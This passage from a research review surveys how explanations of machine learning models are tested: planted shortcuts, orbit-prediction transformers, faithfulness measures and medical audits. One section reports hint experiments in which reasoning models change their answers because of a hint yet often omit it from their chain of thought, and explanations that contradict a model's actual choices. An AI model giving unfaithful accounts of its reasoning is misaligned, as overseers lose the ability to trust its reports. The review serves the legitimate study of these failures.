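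*The XAI Paradox*, an earlier paper from the same group (Steging, Schomaker and Verheij), warned that if a system's reasoning is unsound, an explanation of it will be unsound too. The SHAP results point to a further danger, because in this case an explanation of an unsound rule looked sound. Steging and colleagues therefore recommend a separate check in three steps: confirming that accuracy is high, having people who know the subject design test cases for particular conditions, and measuring performance on those cases.

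### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The benefit rule has several separate parts, and a network can drop one of them with little loss of accuracy. A law of physics is more compact. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

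Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

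Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To see whether the transformer had picked up anything like this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a new task. They first used the planets of our own solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The predictions for the other points were poor.

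They then fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find a formula that reproduced its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a computer search through formulas built from operations such as addition, multiplication and sines. Searches on five random samples gave five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance *r*.

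Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true state of each system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) and had it predict the force at each new point from the two most similar points in its training data. The same search then recovered Newton's law from the model's predictions in all five samples, so the data and the search procedure were good enough to find the law when the predictions followed it.

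One possible objection is that a planet's positions give little information about its mass, on which the force depends. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. The experiments largely address this. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removed the masses from the problem. In the larger test, they supplied the force at two points of every test orbit. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, but the resulting formula, *F* ∝ *m*₁/e^*r*, was still wrong.

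#### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on the state of a solar system. The inductive bias probe is a more general test. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data leave several possible. If a model has learned the state behind its data, it should rely on that state when it learns a new task from a few examples. The probe works as follows:

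1. The researchers propose a state. For orbits, it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. For orbits, they made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each using a different random linear function of the state.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. They give every copy the same new inputs and record, for each pair of inputs, how similar the predictions are across the copies.
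5. They do the same with a comparison model that receives the state directly, and check whether both models treat the same pairs as similar.

The probe tests for a pattern across all the copies instead of scoring the individual predictions for accuracy, because many functions of the state could fit 100 examples. The orbit model failed because it made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

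Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an eight-by-eight board. They trained networks of five designs on written sequences of moves, without ever showing them a board. The state is the board position, and different sequences can lead to the same position. For this task the new datasets give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random, and the probe reduces to two measures:

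respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

Both scores are rescaled so that 0 means the predictions carry no information about the board and 1 is perfect. A model needs to do well on both, because one that outputs 1 for every input would respect state perfectly without distinguishing between any states.

The networks' preferred next move was legal at least 99% of the time. They scored much lower on the probe, at 0.56–0.70 for respecting state and 0.61–0.80 for distinguishing it. The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An identical transformer that had not first been trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 after training on the same small datasets, so by these measures learning to predict moves had not helped.

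Training on Othello had taught the network something about the board, however. After more extensive training on a new task, deciding which colour has more tiles, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, and the one without Othello training 75.4%. The mistakes suggest that the networks had learned enough about the board to tell which moves were legal, which is all they needed to predict a legal move. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. On the probe, too, the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both.

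#### Who supplied the explanation

Neither the orbit model nor the Othello networks output a rule. The orbit model produced numbers, and the researchers inferred the formulas from the behaviour of fine-tuned copies. Symbolic regression returns a best formula even when the predictions follow no simple law, so the five strange formulas are better read as evidence that the network's force predictions followed no single law than as proof that it contained five laws of gravity. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe has a similar limit. Researchers can use it to reject a state they propose, but not to discover which one the model uses instead.

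### A reply: the design of the network decides

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because its design lacked three properties, and that transformers can represent Newtonian forces when the design is changed to include them.

The first is *spatial smoothness*. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word in a vocabulary. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the published model had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its numbers had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances inaccurately will struggle to compute a force that depends on distance.

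Smaller experiments on simple waves showed how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins *V* and the amount of training data *D*:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the positions coarser. The alternative is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which need no map.

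That creates a problem of *stability*. A model that predicts a long orbit uses each predicted position as input for the next, so small errors build up. Ordinary numbers don't limit these errors, and a predicted planet can fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which trained the network to handle imperfect inputs. With suitable noise, networks using ordinary numbers predicted better than networks using bins at every amount of data tested. Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better, and Liu and colleagues think the lack of noise in that earlier training may explain the difference.

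Even with both changes, the network did not arrive at a Newtonian solution. It also needed *temporal locality*, which Liu and colleagues imposed by shortening the context, the number of past positions the network can see. The reason lies in the form of Newton's law. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + Δ*t*² **a**(*t*)

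where **r** is the position and **a** is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Two past positions are therefore enough, provided the network works out the acceleration. If it can see 100 positions, it has another option: it can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

Liu and colleagues tested for both solutions with linear probes, which check whether a weighted sum of the network's internal values reproduces a chosen quantity.

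| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| **100** | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the network represented the force almost exactly, and with 100 it represented the ellipse. At intermediate lengths, the representation shifted gradually from one to the other. The long-context networks predicted later positions more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between these networks by accuracy alone would therefore pick the one that represented the force less well.

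The reply shows that transformers can avoid the original failure, but not that the short-context network would pass the original test. Liu and colleagues used linear probes throughout and did not repeat the fine-tuning experiments or the inductive bias probe. A linear probe shows that a quantity is available inside a network, but not that the network would use it in a new task. Their problem was also simpler, with one planet and the same sun in every orbit, so the network never had to deal with different masses. And the people who chose a context of two positions already knew the form of Newton's law. For an undiscovered law, nobody would know in advance which context length to choose or which quantity to probe for.

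The long-context network's explanation is hard to call wrong, because a single planet's orbit is an ellipse and the network describes it as one. But that description is inadequate for questions about forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network of this kind would also fail on motions unlike those in its training data.

### Shortcuts planted to test explanation methods

In the experiments on law and physics, researchers chose the whole rule. To test explanation methods on images, researchers can plant just one shortcut and see whether the method points to it. They first have to establish that the model uses the shortcut, because a model may ignore it and rely on the rest of the image, in which case an explanation that leaves the shortcut out would be correct.

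Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made the shortcut the only useful information. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered every image that had been given one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network with over 95% accuracy had to be using the alteration. An ideal method would put close to 100% of its total score on the altered region. SHAP, the best of the five methods tested, averaged 69%. Scores spread at random would have averaged 40%, because the region covered 40% of the image on average. The results varied widely between types of alteration, and methods often missed that the absence of a watermark was the reason for a negative prediction.

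The same researchers ran a similar test on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive, and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The networks were over 97% accurate. Some researchers treat a network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as an explanation. The altered words received 8.6% of the total attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the text. Systems that first select a few words and then predict from those alone found nearly all the altered words. But when only half of each review contained the informative articles, these systems also selected articles from the uninformative half.

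In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in the situation developers face, where nobody has told them what the shortcut is. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to an ordinary image changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. They compared these models with normal models in which this happened less than 10% of the time.

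When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, gradient-based heatmaps highlighted it, but they also highlighted it for normal models. On the dog photographs, the similarity between a plain gradient heatmap and an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. No method reliably revealed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For models that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction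 depends on a concept that the user has defined, so it can test for a shortcut such as a tag only if someone has thought of it.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion with different methods. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added one of three shortcuts (a small tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction) to between 0% and 100% of the images showing the condition. They tested explanations only on images where adding the shortcut changed the prediction, and measured how much of the shortcut fell within the top-scoring 10% of pixels. SHAP did extremely well with the tag but poorly with the lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions on its own heatmaps, gave the most balanced results. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, scored about the same whether or not the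 network had trained on images with the shortcut.

The two X-ray experiments are compatible. Both found gradient methods unreliable, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or Attri-Net. Sun and colleagues also gave their scoring program the location of the shortcut, which is an easier test than asking a person to notice it. Their advice to prefer SHAP for checking an existing network is reasonable among the methods they compared. However, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that a heatmap showing no shortcut does not prove that the network isn't using one.

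#### Later work on finding shortcuts

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity scores Adebayo and colleagues used are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between kinds of explanation. They trained 100 image classifiers with a planted shortcut and 100 without. In place of a human viewer, they trained another machine learning model to tell from an explanation which group a classifier belonged to. From heatmaps, this model scored 99–100% on a set of simple 3D shapes and 72–83% on a set of flat shapes, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even with images that did not contain the shortcut, where the heatmaps showed nothing obvious to a person.

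So heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to see. The second model could use that evidence because it had learned from dozens of classifiers already known to have the same shortcut. A hospital with one classifier and an unsuspected problem would not have those examples.

More recent methods look for patterns across a whole dataset, so nobody has to inspect images one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings between models. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that this kind of pooling works best when the shortcut is always in the same place. Shortcuts that are unknown and vary between images remain difficult. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a prediction back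 to regions of the training images. When its developers planted a patch in a larger share of the training images, a larger share of the highest-scoring pixels fell on it.

Methods that score whole concepts instead of pixels can also fail. In a test on photographs of celebrities' faces, *Hide and Seek* (2026) made a planted shortcut increasingly reliable, so a network needed the real content less. The scores for real concepts should have fallen, but with one existing method they jumped when the shortcut became perfectly reliable, at the same point that the network's accuracy on images without the shortcut collapsed.

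### From artificial tasks to real ones

None of these experiments can show how often working models rely on shortcuts, because the researchers deliberately made the shortcuts highly predictive and selected or trained models that used them. A planted tag is also a simple target because there is only one, its location is known, and it has nothing to do with the disease. A real dataset may contain several weaker shortcuts, some mixed up with genuine signs of illness. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a feature is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject. They could decide easily in their own experiments because they had added the feature themselves.

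Tests of individual conditions are also limited, because people can write them only for conditions they already know. Steging and colleagues could write one for any part of the benefit rule because they knew the whole rule. A dermatologist could design similar cases for the known signs of melanoma, but not for undiscovered ones.

It is also unclear how far results from small, specialised networks apply to large general models. Vafa and colleagues briefly tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

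For explanation methods, a failure in an artificial test is more informative than a success. If a method misses a large watermark that entirely determines a model's output, there is little reason to trust it with a faint one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that before using a method on a real model, developers should routinely train a similar model that is certain to rely on a known feature and check that the method finds it.

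## Tests of whether an explanation describes the model

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know at least one thing a good explanation should reveal. But for a working model, nobody has the true explanation to compare with, so tests of faithfulness check what would follow if the explanation were true. A faithful explanation should let someone predict what the model will do with other inputs, including inputs changed on purpose.

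Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model. When explaining a script that contained the function randomNum(max, min), the model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9. The function returns 2 to 11, because it picks a number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. One possible explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled the model, in which case neutral names should remove the mistake. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

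### Removing the features an explanation names

The usual test for feature attribution is to remove or alter features one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and record the model's output each time. If the scores are faithful, the output should change quickly. A variant starts with an empty input and adds the features back. Baer and colleagues note that the results depend on how the tester alters the features, and different versions of the test can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

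The main difficulty is that a removed feature has to be replaced with something. If a tester covers part of an X-ray with a black square, the network receives a kind of image that was not in its training data. Its output may change because the square is unfamiliar, even if that part of an ordinary X-ray has no effect on the output. Tables of data have the same problem. If a loan applicant is 60 and has 40 years of work experience, changing only the age to 20 describes a person who cannot exist, and nothing in training prepared the model to produce a sensible output for that case.

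Some researchers retrain the model on data without the feature, so that the altered inputs resemble the training data. But the retrained model may follow a different rule. If a pneumonia classifier relied entirely on a hospital's metal marker, it might learn to use the cloudy patch just as accurately after retraining on X-rays without markers. The tester could then wrongly conclude that the original model hadn't used the marker.

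### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose building a new predictor from nothing but the explanation and measuring how well it reproduces the model's outputs on unseen data. Their simplest case is the partial dependence plot (PDP), a curve that shows how the average output changes with one feature:

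*c*ⱼ(*v*) = (average output if feature *j* were *v* in every case) − (average output)

To rebuild the output for a new case, they read each curve at that case's feature values and add the readings:

rebuilt output = average output + *c*₁(*x*₁) + *c*₂(*x*₂) + … + *c*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Selbæk and Hammer also tested accumulated local effects (ALE), which builds each curve from small changes within narrow ranges of the feature and so avoids most impossible combinations of feature values. SHAP and LIME score one case at a time. To turn those scores into curves, they grouped cases with similar values of a feature and averaged its scores within each group. They avoided training a flexible model on the curves because it could have learned things from the data that the explanation did not contain.

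The table gives the average R² on 13 real datasets with four types of model. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the model's average output. For the "shuffled" column, the researchers attached each curve's values to the wrong feature values. For the last column, they stretched or shrank each curve to fit the model's outputs better.

| Method | Intact | Shuffled | Intact and rescaled |
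|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAP** | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.82 |
| **ALE** | 0.71 | −0.74 | 0.81 |
| **PDP** | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.81 |
| **LIME** | 0.54 | −0.22 | 0.76 |

The collapse after shuffling shows that the test responds to the content of an explanation. However, a control that used no explanation method scored nearly as high as the best methods. Selbæk and Hammer grouped and averaged the model's own outputs and reached 0.78 after rescaling. SHAP, ALE and PDP scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, and LIME scored lower. SHAP's lead does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because they concern a model's behaviour near one input, while this score averages over many cases.

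The ranking depends on the data. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP. When the artificial features were strongly correlated (0.85), PDP curves reproduced two models built from decision trees well, with an R² of about 0.9, but reproduced a neural network (0.54) and a support vector machine (0.62) poorly. Selbæk and Hammer suspect, but did not test directly, that the impossible combinations of feature values are responsible, because a tree model's outputs stay within the range it learned in training, while the smoother models can give extreme outputs for inputs far from the data.

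An accurate explanation can get a low score. Suppose the hospital-visit benefit depends only on its distance condition (near for an in-patient, far for an out-patient), half of the claimants live near, and half of those at each distance visit in-patients. Then half of the people at each distance qualify, as do half of those visiting each type of patient, so both PDP curves are flat. Each curve is accurate, but adding them gives 0.5 for everyone and an R² of 0. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when features are independent, the PDP curves give the best summary that treats features separately, so whatever they miss comes from combinations of features.

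#### Testing the tests

Selbæk and Hammer also tested whether common quality measures can distinguish a good explanation from a damaged one. They damaged explanations by a known amount and counted how often each measure rated the intact version better. Random ratings would favor the intact version half the time.

| Measure | Intact preferred to noisy | Intact preferred to shuffled |
|---|---|---|
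| **Faithfulness correlation** | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| **Rebuilding the model** | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| **Infidelity** | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| **Sparseness** | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| **Complexity** | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the model's output changes in line with the explanation's scores. It did as well as rebuilding, despite the problem of unusual inputs. Infidelity, which makes small random changes to the input, usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Explanations score better on sparseness and complexity when they concentrate on a few features. Random noise can make an explanation look more concentrated, so developers who choose a method by those two measures may choose a worse description of the model.

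### Trying to prove a written explanation false

An explanation in words can be treated as a scientific hypothesis. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Explainable to Explained AI* with a model that estimates risk in colorectal cancer from microscope images of tissue. Their explanation, based on earlier analyses of the model, was that aggressive tumour regions and tumour growing into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it.

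They tested it by sliding a small window across the tissue so that it gradually took in a new feature. This keeps the tissue real, although the window also loses some tissue at its other edge. They checked three claims:

- Healthy glands should have lowered the score, but they raised it, and the researchers often saw this elsewhere.
- Immune cells should also have lowered the score. In the example they raised it, although many other regions with immune cells had low scores.
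- Fat cells mixed with tumour cells should have raised the score, and they consistently did.

The researchers then tried to measure how well the whole explanation predicted the model's scores. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, described 132 pieces of tissue and used the explanation to judge whether each would score high or low. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, its judgments scored 0.62 with the detailed explanation, 0.55 with a nonsense explanation about cows and camels, and 0.38 with a reversed explanation, in which immune cells raise the score and tumour cells lower it. On the 29 pieces with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation reached 0.79, but a two-sentence version about tumour cells and immune cells reached 0.77. The overall score could identify a bad explanation, but it did not expose the false claims that the researchers had found using sliding windows.

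Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. They imagine a system that translates English into Spanish, trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One unit inside the network makes the translation masculine. It could represent "doctor", which would suggest a bias, or "male", which would not. Both descriptions predict the unit's activity perfectly on the training data, so only a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another job could show which is right. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods against these standards, and none met all three.

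### Asking people to predict the output

In the forward simulation experiment by Baer and colleagues, people used heatmaps of varying correctness to predict a simulated classifier's output. The researchers drew lines that wandered at random and added a peak or a valley covering 15% of each line's length. The output was "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley. The random wandering produced similar bumps, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added peak or valley. The heatmap showed where to look but not which of the two shapes to look for. Participants learned from 20 examples with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

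| Overlap between heatmap and deciding region | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| **85%** | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| **70%** | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| **55%** | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would score 50%. Scores dropped clearly at 70% overlap, and lowering the overlap further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive because the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7.

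With a fully correct heatmap, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right while many others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% overlap, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though as a group they barely did better than guessing.

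Many people did poorly at forward simulation even with a perfectly correct heatmap, so poor performance is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. The explanation may instead be hard to use. Every participant had a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

### Using language models as the predictors

Language models can make these predictions in much larger numbers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a test of 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second patient, first without the explanation and then with it. Both patients came from real data and differed in at most two features, which avoids impossible combinations. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the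 explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9% and the replacements 31.7%. The models' own explanations gave the larger gain in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the replacements gave around 90% of the gain, so most of the benefit could come from sensible reasons that any capable model might give for that answer.

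Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

Some failures arise because a model gives different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that testers should not treat a single run as definitive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calculates that a predictor that always predicted the model Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have a gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

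Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a language model's activations, the values it computes while processing an input. One answers questions about the activations, one describes them in words, and one breaks them into labelled features. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and edited the prompts, as in the randomNum example. A predictor then judged whether each edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made these predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone did, with either of the two models tested or any of the three families of predictor. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with a planted quirk, so success with planted quirks may not carry over to natural behaviour. The tools may have failed to help partly because their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour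 but not the link between them. The word descriptions explicitly identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

### Whether a scientific explanation improves forecasts

Swapping explanations can also test claims about the world. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, had AI research agents explain why a planned change to a machine learning experiment, such as stronger regularisation, should affect the result. A language model then forecast the result in three situations: with only a description of the experiment, with the matching explanation as well, or with an explanation written for another case. Two differences measure the value of the explanation:

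gain over description = error with description only − error with matching explanation

gain over swap = error with swapped explanation − error with matching explanation

Across 336 cases, the researchers could not confirm that explanations improved the forecasts. In 72 experiments on predicting the toxicity of chemicals, the average error was 0.0206 with the description, 0.0204 with the matching explanation and 0.0202 with the swapped one. The explanations did make forecasts agree more with each other, but that agreement would have been a misleading sign of accuracy. Two forecasts of the same result differed 64.5% less with the matching explanation and 59.1% less with the swapped one.

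The toxicity experiments replaced each explanation with a similar one, from the same test and with the same planned change and amount of data. In a separate set of 120 cases, the replacements concerned a different change, and the matching explanations did better on one of the measures. The comparison with the plain description is more informative, and it also showed no confirmed gain. The forecasting model could use good information. In 40 artificial tasks, a true note about the mathematical form of the data reduced the average error from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points, while a false note raised it to 8.2.

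### Hints in a chain of thought

Testers can check whether a language model's chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to the one the hint suggests, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that influence. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using cues such as attributing an answer to an authority figure or arranging earlier examples so that the position of the correct option followed a pattern. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these cues systematically affected the answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their written reasoning.

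In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Young tested the same six types of hint on 12 openly available models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was a user's suggested answer, the average was 53.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the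 final answers may also leave out the hint because they are shorter.

These rates are approximate, because they depend on a judgment about what counts as mentioning a hint. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a user suggests an answer, two of the methods had a kappa of just 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

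Hint tests also cover only the one kind of influence that the tester has chosen. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that such hints influence newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions. Sun likewise warns that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not transfer to others.

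Other researchers cut a model's chain of thought short or insert a mistake into it, then check whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that chains tend to be faithful when a model needs the written steps to solve the problem. On easier questions, a model may settle on its answer early and keep writing. A faithful chain on a hard problem is therefore little reason to trust a chain on an easy one.

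### Why the tests need access to the model

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing it with what the model does for other inputs, so the tester needs at least permission to run the model. A patient who receives only one diagnosis and one heatmap cannot do this. Some methods also need the model's internal values. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that gradient-based checks are nearly impossible for language models because the models are large and companies keep them private. Researchers therefore often rely on inputs and outputs alone. Hint tests also need the chain of thought, and Young's figures suggest that someone who could read only the final answers would see far fewer acknowledgements of the hint.

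Being able to run the model also makes some explanations less necessary. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a tester can try an edited prompt instead of predicting its effect. An explanation is more useful when it suggests an edit the tester would not have thought of.

### Faithful explanations of unsound rules

An explanation can pass these tests even if the model's rule is bad. One that names the metal marker would pass because it accurately describes the pneumonia classifier's rule. Similarly, when a language model copies an answer from a hint, a chain of thought that describes the copying is faithful, even though the model did not work out the answer.

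Schirris and colleagues recognised the higher scores for healthy glands as a possible fault because they knew healthy glands are not a sign of aggressive cancer. They expected these scores to matter most on slides with little tumour, where the glands might have more influence on the patient's overall score.

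## Audits of working models in medicine and science

In an audit, the auditors change an input or move the model to a new setting, and measure how the output responds. Experts in the subject then judge whether that response makes sense. Audits need this judgement, unlike experiments with an invented rule, because nobody has a complete rule for melanoma or the weather. The measurement can be as reliable as in any experiment, but the judgement is limited by what the experts know.

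### Two early cases

The best-known medical example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A system that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk than others. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, however, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would have lost the care that kept their risk low. The project's neural network was more accurate, but the team decided not to use it on patients because nobody could check what it had learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) revisited the problem with a model that shows the effect of each feature as a readable curve. The model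 also learned the asthma pattern, but doctors could see it and correct it.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited models built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models did very well on test images from the sources they had trained on and much worse on images from other hospitals. The positive and negative training images often came from different sources, so the models could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. The auditors found that the models relied partly on text markers and on how the patient was positioned. People could see the drop in accuracy without any medical knowledge, whereas the asthma pattern looked wrong only to someone who knew the disease.

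### What five melanoma classifiers respond to

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Scanoma and SSCD are smartphone apps. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm is an early version of a classifier that later gained approval in Europe. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller model based on the winner of a 2020 competition.

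Heatmaps are of limited use for skin lesions, because colour and texture spread over the whole image. The auditors instead trained a second network, a generator, to redraw each photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. Training rewarded the generator for images that looked realistic, stayed close to the original and produced the intended output. The original form of this technique also rewarded the generator for imitating other typical features of the target class, including details that did not affect the classifier's output. The auditors removed that reward so that differences between the two versions would be more likely to be ones that affected the output.

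They did this with 20,260 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They discarded pairs that had visual artefacts or failed to produce the intended outputs. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of the remaining images, blind and in random order. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

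| Difference the dermatologists noted | Effect on the classifiers | Medical sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Darker lesion** | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| **More colours in the lesion** | Usually more malignant | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| **Brown spots on the surrounding skin** | Depends on the classifier | Absent from diagnostic guidelines, but may reflect age or sun exposure |
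| **Hair on the surrounding skin** | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images | Doubtful, but may hint at where on the body the lesion is |
| **Pinker image** | Depends on the classifier | Almost certainly an effect of lighting or camera settings |
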